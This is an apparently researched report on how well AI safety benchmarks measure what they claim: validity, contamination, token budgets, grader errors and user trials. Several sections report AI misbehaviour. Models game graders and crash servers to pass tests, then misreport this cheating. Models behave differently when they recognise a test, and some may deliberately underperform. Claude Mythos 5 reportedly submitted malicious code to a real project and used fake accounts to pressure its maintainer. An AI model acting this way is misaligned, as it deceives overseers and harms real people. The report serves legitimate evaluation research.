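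On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate, or state false things as fact, and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. A question can have several labels, so the shares for all labels add up to more than 100%. Hacking was covered by 31 questions, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats by 17, and autonomy by 5. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or automated AI research, or the tendencies toward collusion and conflict between AI systems.

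The large percentages are less informative than they look. The labelling model usually classified questions with factual answers in MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, as tests of hallucination, although a wrong answer may only reflect missing knowledge. More than 36,000 questions got the "reliability" label, but Prandi and colleagues note that no benchmark in the set systematically tests whether a model gives the same answer on another day. Some labels are hard to believe. For example, 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, were classified as tests of a tendency to use abilities harmfully. The total also seems inflated, because MMLU contributes 115,700 questions but its test set has only about 14,000. Most of the rest appears to be training material that comes with it.

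The finding of zero coverage is probably right for these six benchmarks, but it does not apply to every benchmark. Prandi and colleagues chose mostly tests that five large developers often reported. They left out tests of coding and mathematics, as well as SecureBio's biosecurity tests, although their survey lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users of the SecureBio tests. The hacking tests of OpenAI's Astra models would not have counted either. Caban therefore overstates the result by describing it as zero coverage across all public benchmarks. A safer conclusion is that a supplier who reports only famous general benchmarks has provided almost no evidence about loss of control.

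Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, looked at 210 benchmarks that were built for safety. They sorted them by how well people already understood the risk:

- 170 (81%) test for known risks with fixed triggers, such as a list of prompts that are meant to produce insults.
- 33 search for new forms of a known risk, for example by automatically varying attacks.
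- 5 cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but that safety tests tend to ignore, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data.
- 2 look for behaviour that nobody had predicted.

The last figure partly reflects a limit of all benchmarks, because it is hard to write a scoring rule for a failure that nobody has imagined. The gaps in how the tests run are more avoidable. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks use single exchanges instead of conversations, so they would not cover a claimant who reveals a crisis gradually over ten messages.

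Research on loss of control outside the standard benchmarks is thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) used the types of validity set out by Salaudeen and colleagues to rate 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation. No study achieved high external validity. They called the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The studies cover systems up to mid-2025, so the ratings are already old. Better evidence may be hard to get, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape control could itself be dangerous.

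### Probability and severity in safety benchmarks

Most safety benchmarks measure neither the probability of a harm nor its severity. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or only on the share of answers that pass. Some papers call this share a "probability" of unsafe behaviour, but it is only a frequency on prompts the benchmark's makers selected. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels with something like earlier research or an industry standard. Yu and colleagues regard their counts as indicative because people coded the papers by hand.

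They propose multiplying the failure rate by how common such requests are in real use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench 2024, and the shares of real requests come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Type of request | Refused in the test | Share of real requests | Estimated failures per 100,000 requests |
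|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column is calculated from the formula. Yu and colleagues print different figures for the last two rows, equivalent to 1,150 and 120, which appear to be mistakes. With the correct arithmetic, sexual content, not violence, has the most estimated failures. Its failure rate is about seven times that for self-harm, but its estimated number of failures is about 800 times as high.

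These estimates are rough because most people who mention violence to a chatbot are not asking for anything harmful, and the prompts in a safety test are probably harder to handle than ordinary ones. The formula also ignores severity, even though one bad answer about self-harm could be worse than hundreds of explicit stories. But it uses the right kind of information, and the benefits agency could apply it to its own helpline records.

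Yu and colleagues take a further step with copyright. In HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo reproduced protected text in 0.6% of the relevant tests. They assume that about 1% of requests are attempts of this kind, that 0.2% of infringements lead to a legal claim, that a medium-sized service gets 3.6 million requests a year, and that a claim costs $31,591 on average:

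0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,600,000 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000 a year

Only the first of the five numbers is a benchmark score. The other four come from outside the test, and a given percentage error in any of them changes the result as much as the same percentage error in the score.

Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers, which shows that comparing failure rates alone can be misleading. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave responses below the standard for "good" 12.5% of the time. They estimate that the potential harm from the OpenAI model is about 14 times as great because ChatGPT has many more teenage users. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had a lower failure rate, 9.7%, but about seven times the potential harm of the Anthropic model. The estimates depend on assumptions about how often teenagers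 seek such advice, and they do not count actual injuries.

### Agreement between benchmarks with the same name

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested convergent and discriminant validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two valid bias benchmarks, for example, should rank models in much the same order and agree more with each other than with tests of reasoning.

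They first labelled each benchmark according to what its makers said it measured, using four labels for ability (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven for safety (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour). They dropped four benchmarks on which the better models scored too close together and four whose results depended too much on answer format. For each pair of the remaining 48, they compared the rankings of the models using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

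Benchmarks labelled as measuring the same ability agreed consistently, but those that shared the label refusal, safety detection or bias often did not. Many of the correlations between them were close to zero or negative. A supplier could therefore truthfully report a good result "for bias" by choosing the bias benchmark on which its model ranks highest, even if the model ranks near the bottom on another.

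Model rankings on reasoning tests correlated about as strongly with rankings on knowledge tests as with rankings on other reasoning tests, so both kinds of test may mostly reflect one general ability. Several kinds of safety benchmark (ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour) correlated more strongly with ability tests than with other benchmarks of the same kind. A better score on one of these safety benchmarks may therefore mean only that the model is more capable.

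Desai and colleagues checked this with individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them twice, once from a single score per model and once from a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Separate scores improved accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for pairs with the same ability label and 3.2 points for pairs with the same safety label. Both gains are small, but the larger gain for safety pairs is consistent with the rankings.

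The most important result for fairness concerns BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, because its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. A typical question describes Maria and John going to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may be bad at reasoning from a text. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Prandi and colleagues found that BBQ supplied 96.4% of the bias questions in their set, so heavy reliance on BBQ is a weakness of current practice.

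In another bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, a model uses details such as race, sex, age and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the test compares the predictions between groups. A model with more information about real income inequality may predict larger gaps and so get a worse fairness score. Desai and colleagues found that the test's scores correlated more closely with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks.

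Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format also predicted agreement between results, about twice as strongly as a shared label did. Multiple-choice refusal tests, for instance, grouped with other multiple-choice tests and not with refusal tests in which a language model graded free answers. Gender-bias and racial-bias results from the same benchmark agreed more than gender-bias results from different benchmarks.

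Benchmarks for one pair of safety concepts, refusal and over-refusal, worked well. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. Models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other, as expected if some models are more cautious than others. An agency that sees both scores can tell a careful chatbot from one that refuses nearly everything.

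Good safety tests could still agree only weakly, because "bias" may cover several behaviours that have little to do with each other. Desai and colleagues make this point. They did not remove the effect of general ability from the correlations, and they used only single exchanges in English or other languages in Latin script. The main results were similar for models from before and after October 2024. Whatever explains the weak agreement, a buyer who sees only the word "bias" does not know what the supplier tested.

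### HarmBench and "harmful refusal"

Refusing harmful requests is perhaps the best candidate for a single safety property, since developers deliberately train models to do it. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether one such property could explain HarmBench results, using data on 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford University. Four of the leaderboard's data sets might measure refusal. On three, the models passed 92% to 94% of the time, which left too little variation to analyse. The pass rate on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%.

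Stewart and colleagues analyzed 398 HarmBench prompts: 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 harmful requests within a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models graded each answer, and the researchers counted it as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

The main test was whether a single tendency to refuse explained the results. If it did, one number per model, together with the difficulty of each prompt, should predict which prompts the model passes. The researchers fitted statistical models to 80% of the results and predicted the other 20%, repeating this with five different splits. The best version with one number per model gave the actual results a typical probability of about 72%. A version with three numbers, one for each type of prompt, raised this to about 77% and did better in all five splits. A version with seven numbers, one for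 each subject such as cybercrime or harassment, was only slightly better than the version with three.

The copyright prompts explain much of the gap, because a model's ability to reproduce a song depends largely on whether it memorised the song in training, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse dangerous requests. Without those prompts, separate scores for direct and contextual requests still did better than a single score in every split, but they only raised the typical probability from about 75% to 76%. The models' estimated tendencies on the two types were also correlated at 0.785. So there is strong evidence that HarmBench as a whole does not measure a single property, but without the copyright prompts, one score might be a reasonable approximation for the rest.

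The mixture can matter in practice. Suppose one chatbot refuses 90% of the direct and contextual requests and 30% of the copyright requests, while another refuses 70% and 90%, respectively. Both score 75% overall. The benefits agency should probably prefer the first, but could not tell them apart by their overall scores.

Stewart and colleagues also compared developers. They found 13 HarmBench prompts that OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall tendency to refuse were not equally likely to pass. If HarmBench measured only refusal, those models should have been equally likely to pass every prompt. When the researchers matched models separately on each type of prompt, the difference remained on only 1 prompt. The overall score may have made the developers look different only because it combines different behaviours. But the researchers acknowledge that matching on narrower scores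 can also hide real differences between developers, and with 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, this test is much weaker evidence than the first.

The results apply to these 81 models and to HELM's grading method. Models from one developer resemble each other, so the effective sample size is smaller than 81. HarmBench's original grading method might give a different pattern.

### The case for imperfect benchmarks

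Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of this criticism, because a flawed test can still detect a change between versions and may also rank different systems correctly. Stewart and colleagues say that a combined score can still rank overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), who reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap*, similarly conclude that scores remain useful evidence if readers consider validity, leaked questions and how the test was run.

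The defence is strongest for ability. Different ability benchmarks rank models in similar orders, so a buyer who wants a generally capable model will rarely choose badly by using any good benchmark. The defence is weaker for bias, because bias benchmarks rank models differently. It may also fail if one developer has trained its model on the benchmark questions and a competitor has not.

Ranking also requires models to have different scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Keeping the test questions secret did not appear to reduce saturation once a benchmark was in wide use. A saturated test cannot support a claim that one leading model is safer than another, but it can still serve as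 a screen. A new model that passes 60% of prompts where almost every other model passes 93% clearly has a problem.

Publishing detailed results would make imperfect tests more useful. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators release each question, the test conditions, and each model's response and score in a common format. Its authors have built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

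Records of which models answered each question correctly can expose faults that an average score hides. On a sound question, models that do well on the rest of the test should succeed more often than models that do badly. One study found questions in MMLU with no such relationship, or the opposite one, which suggests that the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. The study also examined a test of simple deduction, in which a model reads that wolves fear mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must work out what Emily fears. Grouping the questions by which models got them right separated them almost exactly by answer, with "wolf" in one group and "sheep" in another. Success on the test therefore seems to depend partly on which animal a model tends to name.

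Stewart and colleagues could test HarmBench only because HELM publishes results for each prompt. With such data, outsiders can remove bad questions and recalculate the scores, or report three scores where the developer reported one.

One objection to publishing benchmark questions is that developers could more easily train on them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* responds that developers also need to know the questions to keep them out of training data, and suggests delayed release or access for approved researchers. This only partly answers the objection, because publication also helps developers who want to cheat. But some checks do not require the questions. The test of dimensionality needs only the type of each item and a table of which models passed which items, which a company could publish without revealing the prompts.

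The other objection is that releasing responses takes extra work, but every evaluation already produces them, so the work is mainly formatting and checking. Small organisations would gain the most, because these methods need results from dozens of models and a small organisation like the benefits agency has only one chatbot. However, the released data would not cover anything the benchmark has no questions about.

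### The best and weakest instruments

The audits do not follow NIST's list of trustworthiness characteristics, so ranking the instruments involves judgement. The table gives a reasonable reading of the evidence.

| Characteristic | State of the benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The best for accuracy, where different benchmarks agree, but most do not test whether performance is stable over time |
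| Safe | Mixed: refusal and over-refusal work well as a pair, but few tests grade severity or use long conversations |
| Secure and resilient | Good for revealing weaknesses, poor for showing that there are none |
| Privacy-enhanced | Weak: results follow general ability more than they follow other privacy tests |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Weak: there are many tests, but they often disagree, and the most popular score partly reflects reasoning |
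| Explainable and interpretable | Absent from the 56 benchmarks that Desai and colleagues tested |
| Accountable and transparent | Also absent, and mostly a matter for documents and people instead of test scores |

Explainability and accountability have the fewest instruments, but a buyer can easily notice when a supplier has no score for them. Fairness is the more serious problem in practice, because a supplier can nearly always produce a number for it. For the benefits chatbot, a direct comparison would be better than a general bias benchmark. The agency could have its experts grade answers to questions from claimants of different ages, ethnic groups and first languages, and compare the rates of serious error. This would show whether one group gets worse advice about its benefits, though it would not measure fairness as a whole.

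## Experiments on how test conditions change scores

Even if the agency compared the chatbot's error rates for different groups of claimants, it would have results from only one set of test conditions. The error rates might change if the supplier had trained the chatbot on the questions, if the chatbot had more time to search the rulebook, or if a program marked the answers. Researchers can measure these effects by changing the test while keeping the system the same.

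The direction of an error matters as well as its size. A capability claim is that a system can do something, and a safety claim is that it cannot or will not cause some harm. A test condition that inflates scores makes a benefits chatbot look more competent, or a hacking model more dangerous, than it is.

### Questions the system has seen before

Contamination occurs when test questions get into a model's training data. *CoEval* (2026) deliberately contaminated a small open model in a small experiment, training it to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then scored 100% on those questions and 74% on 100 new ones of the same kind. Part of this 26-point drop occurred because the new questions were harder. Without the extra training, the same model also scored lower on them, falling from 62.5% to 53%. Memorisation accounts for the remaining 16 points or so, which was enough to put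 the small model ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on the old questions, although it was behind on the new ones.

Outsiders rarely know what data a developer trained on, so they look for indirect evidence that a model has already seen the test tasks. One method is to change familiar tasks slightly and compare the scores. MaxxBench, a coding test by Lo and Lo, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from an existing benchmark, for example by requiring lower-case file names. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be harder, and the experiment included no model known to be unfamiliar with the originals, so the drops are only suggestive evidence of earlier exposure.

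Verbatim recall is much stronger evidence. The same researchers gave four base models, which have only learned to continue text, a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the reference answers. In one case it reproduced the misspelling "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it and its answer. By this rule, 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K had leaked to ERNIE. For DeepSeek's base model, the figures were 9% and 1%.

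The researchers recalculated the scores, marking every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The correction is harsh because a model might have solved some leaked questions without having seen them. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, fell from 100% to under 4%, which surely understates its programming ability. The benchmarks therefore support little of ERNIE's original lead, but the new ranking does not establish that ERNIE is the weakest model. The correction also misses leaked questions that the model did not recite.

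Another way to detect contamination is to hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. A capable model can work out the right answer but would usually need to remember a particular wrong one. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses this check on new questions and notes that patterns in the options may sometimes help a model guess the hidden one, so a few correct guesses are weak evidence of contamination.

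Contamination inflates capability claims. It can also inflate safety claims based on good behaviour, because a model trained on the prompts in a refusal test may refuse those prompts but comply with rewordings of them. In a test of dangerous abilities, leaked solutions make the model look more dangerous, which is the less harmful mistake. The main remedy is to use new or secret questions. A buyer can also ask the supplier how it looked for leaks and what the score would be without the leaked questions.

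### Budgets, tools and attempts

Modern models can work on a problem for a long time, so their scores depend on when the tester stops them. Testers usually set the limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with the same scaffold. They raised the token limits far above the usual ones on some benchmarks and let the models submit up to 999 answers per run. They ran each task five times with feedback on whether an answer was right and five times without it.

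| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the experiment | Gain from the higher limit (points) | Gain from repeated submissions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
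| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap because further submissions also use tokens, so adding them together would count part of the improvement twice. They are also on different scales for HealthBench, where the first is in benchmark points and the second is the share of runs that reach a fixed score. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied a lot between models.

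The token budget still affects scores on the two software benchmarks, despite their small gains. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. The usual limits are high enough to capture most of that gain, but a tester who stopped at 1 million to save money would miss it.

A test of dangerous abilities that stops early can miss nearly all of what a model can do. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete one of its simulated networks, "The Last Ones", and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test with a limit of 10 million would have given every model a completion rate of zero, however much the models differed. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a low limit rules out the hardest tasks first. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on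 Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which tested seven models on two simulated networks, found that each tenfold increase in computing added roughly the same amount to performance, with no sign of levelling off.

An attacker can exceed the tester's limit. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is a lower bound on what the model can do, but a safety claim needs an upper bound. AISI also measured "time horizons", the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. For the best models on its short hacking tasks, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A developer with a danger threshold of 8 hours could therefore pass or fail the same model by choosing the budget. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

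Allowing feedback and extra attempts in a test suits some claims but not others. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not. A hacker usually gets that kind of feedback by seeing whether a break-in worked, but somebody who asks a chatbot about housing benefit does not know which of three answers is correct. McFadyen and colleagues credited a model with its best submission. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

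A weak set-up therefore understates a model's abilities, which is unfair to the supplier when those abilities are useful and risky for the public when they are dangerous. A generous set-up overstates them if the supplier uses the result to predict ordinary use. The sensible remedy is to report the score at several budgets, raising the budget until the score stops rising if money allows, and to state the tools, prompts and number of attempts. Comparisons between models also need matching budgets.

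### Wrong marks and exploited tests

In the agency's hypothetical example, an automated grader flagged 2.9% of 10,000 answers as seriously wrong when the true rate was 1%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check such graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It also mentions prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that uses this sample to correct the grader's total.

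Suppose benefits experts mark a random 1,000 of the 10,000 answers. They find 10 serious errors in that sample, while the grader flagged 29, so the grader overcounts by 1.9 percentage points. Subtracting this from the grader's 2.9% rate gives a corrected rate of 1.0%. But the margin of error is about 0.9 points either way, wider than the 0.6 points from the experts' 1,000 marks alone, because the grader disagrees with the experts more often than serious errors occur. For rare failures, this simple form of correction is worth using only with a very accurate grader.

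Grading errors can bias a claim in either direction. False alarms make the chatbot look worse than it is, and a lenient grader makes it look better. For example, a lenient grader might count a reply as a refusal because it opens with an apology, even though the rest gives the forbidden instructions.

Agents can also get a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, call this cheating and divide it into two types. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer during the test, often online. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old test records with an AI tool and found successful cheating in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and at least 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench. The CVE-Bench tasks ask an agent to exploit a specific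 software flaw, but some agents instead flooded the server until it crashed, and the scoring program counted this as success. These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases.

The effect can be much larger on other tests. According to NIST's *Background* to that work, the evaluation company Scale AI found that performance fell by about 15% when it blocked models from a website that hosted many of the benchmarks. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, so any success had to come from cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases.

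In that experiment, more capable models generally cheated more. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no such trend in AISI's hacking tests. AISI thinks that how often a model cheats depends substantially on how developers train it, not only on its ability. AISI tested only five models, so it could easily have missed a modest trend. Impossible tasks may also encourage cheating in a way that solvable ones don't.

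All five models sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for one of them, GPT-5.4, as 14.1%. This figure counts attempts, so it is not comparable with CAISI's figures, which count successes. AISI says that its staff review transcripts by hand and that, to the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. Asking the models was not a good substitute for this review because they did not reliably report what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

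Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, and it is also evidence about safety. If a model gets credit for crashing a server without showing that it can exploit the flaw, its hacking score is too high. The model has also ignored the purpose of its instructions, which is a bad sign for anyone who plans to give it access to real systems. The evaluator should remove the run from the capability score and keep it as evidence about behaviour.

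CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes several remedies. The centre now runs coding tests offline and limits online access in hacking tests to software packages and approved websites. It rewrote the CVE-Bench instructions to require agents to use the flaw described. It also now lets agents inspect the software's source code, as human researchers often do, though they still may not look up further details of the flaw. The earlier, broader ban could have led to scores that understated the models' ability. AI reviewers can search the transcripts for rule-breaking, though CAISI's raised many false alarms until staff gave them the intended solutions and examples of acceptable behaviour.

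### Systems that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in 5% of the conversations it treats as real and in none that it detects as tests. If it detects 40% of the tests, its measured rate of harmful advice is 3%. If a new version detects 90%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, although real users receive harmful advice as often as before.

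Investigators faced this problem after an incident in July 2026. AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

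In the original test, Mythos 5 wrongly stated that the people it targeted were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then put a range of models in simulated copies of that test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 again frequently decided that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results, although the behaviour was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

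Newer Claude models attacked less often in these experiments, but AISI (2026) also found that their outputs more often included statements that they were being tested. Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain the lower attack rate. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which it was. A lower attack rate in a test that the model recognises does not show which explanation is right, and both may be partly right.

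*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators looked at the model's internal states as well as its words. In 43% of transcripts, they linked the model's recognition that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the safety results for test recognition.

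The usual worry is that a model that recognises a test will look too safe. Such a model can also make a capability claim too low by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. But Mythos 5 shows that the bias can go the other way, since a model may behave worse when it believes no real people are involved. Järviniemi and colleagues say evaluators should treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem rather than dismiss it as play-acting, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because the people in the July case were real, contrary to what the model believed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* adds that some models say they are in a simulation even in deployment.

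No method fully prevents models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, compare runs with and without obvious clues that it is a test, and publish both the difference in behaviour and how often the model recognised the test. A count based only on what the model writes can miss cases, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

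### NIST's tests with blind data

NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, in July 2026 (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit an unpublished data set and a task, and model providers submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The agency eventually wants hundreds of tasks and data sets, but the programme is in the first of four phases and accepts very few additions.

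The first three tasks involve images. In one, a model classifies measurements of quantum dots, tiny devices used in quantum computing research. In another, it uses a picture of a region of the genome to decide whether software has identified the genetic variants correctly. In the third, it decides whether three frames from a video show a public safety event.

NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists one example model for each task. On the genome task, the model's average error rate is 0.56, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 0.57. If this is a plain average of the false alarm and miss rates, as the name suggests, a coin toss would score 0.50. The result is uncontaminated and quite precise, but readers need a baseline to see how poor it is.

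Blind data prevents a developer from training on the exact test items, whether by accident or on purpose. Common data and scoring also make models easier to compare. But some kinds of contamination remain possible. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that a new, secret question offers little protection if it is based on public material in the model's training data. Models may also have learned the pattern of a type of problem so well that they can solve new examples without the intended reasoning. The paper cites earlier research in which models that did well on newly written word problems often failed when the names or numbers were changed or an irrelevant clause was added.

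Secrecy also does not prevent problems caused by a low token limit, a bad scoring rule, a developer that submits many versions and keeps the best, or a model that recognises the test, and it makes faulty questions harder for outsiders to find. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that performance on the current tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, and that its reports do not endorse any product.

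The benefits agency can learn nothing about its chatbot from the three image tasks. It could act as a data provider and offer NIST a set of confidential helpline questions, which would match the agency's exact use much better than a public benchmark would. But NIST chooses the early data sets by how easy they are to add and how much impact it expects, so the agency might have to wait. The supplier would also have to agree to submit its model.

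### The International Network's guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its best-practice document in the same month, for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests on language models. It covers choosing a test, designing the procedure, eliciting the model's abilities, running the test and finding bugs. The network tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, which company served the model, and which settings they tried and rejected. They should also read transcripts, especially from failed or odd runs, and report any statement by the model that it is being tested.

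The document's scope is narrow. "The interpretation of results is also not in scope," the network writes, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and still have no guidance on whether 0.6% is low enough, or what it implies about claimants. The document also excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, studies of how much a model helps people, and agents, although many of the practices apply to agents. A supplier that cites the document has a good account of how somebody produced a score, but most safety claims need the kinds of evidence that the document excludes.

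One of the network's most useful recommendations is to separate the questions evaluators use to adjust prompts and settings from those they use for the final score. Otherwise they may choose a prompt that happens to suit the test. The network suggests keeping 2 to 5 questions for exploration, about 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. It calls failure to separate the data one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

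The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and they would not suit the benefits agency. They would leave 100 to 150 of its 500 questions for the final evaluation. Even if the chatbot made no serious errors on those, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such errors would be 2% to 3%, well above the agency's 1% limit. Tuning on perhaps 100 questions and keeping the other 400 would be better, because the bound with no errors would then be about 0.75%. A footnote in the document allows for this, noting that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set typically matters more than its share.

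## Trials with users, field tests and monitoring after deployment

Staff at the benefits agency took their 500 questions from helpline records and typed each one in full. A resident with an eviction notice has to work out what to ask, remember to mention a partner's income, and decide whether to believe the reply. The 0.6% error rate doesn't measure how well residents do these things, so that evidence has to come from trials with users, field tests and monitoring after release.

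Several parts of the NIST framework call for evidence from user trials, field tests or monitoring. MEASURE 2.3 covers performance in conditions similar to deployment, and MEASURE 2.4 covers monitoring of the system's behaviour in production. Under MEASURE 4, organisations check whether their measurements work, with help from users and subject experts. This includes checking whether pre-release scores predicted what happened after release.

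### The Oxford trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial in which chatbots that did well alone were little help to the people using them. The lead author, Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford, also led the audit of 445 benchmarks.

The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them medical scenarios written by doctors, ten in all. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever source they liked.

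When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%, on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The transcripts suggest that information was lost in both directions. People often left important symptoms out of their messages, and when a model mentioned a relevant condition, they often left it out of their answer. Two people who described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain received opposite advice.

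The researchers also found that neither standard medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures, which is evidence against replacing user trials with simulated users.

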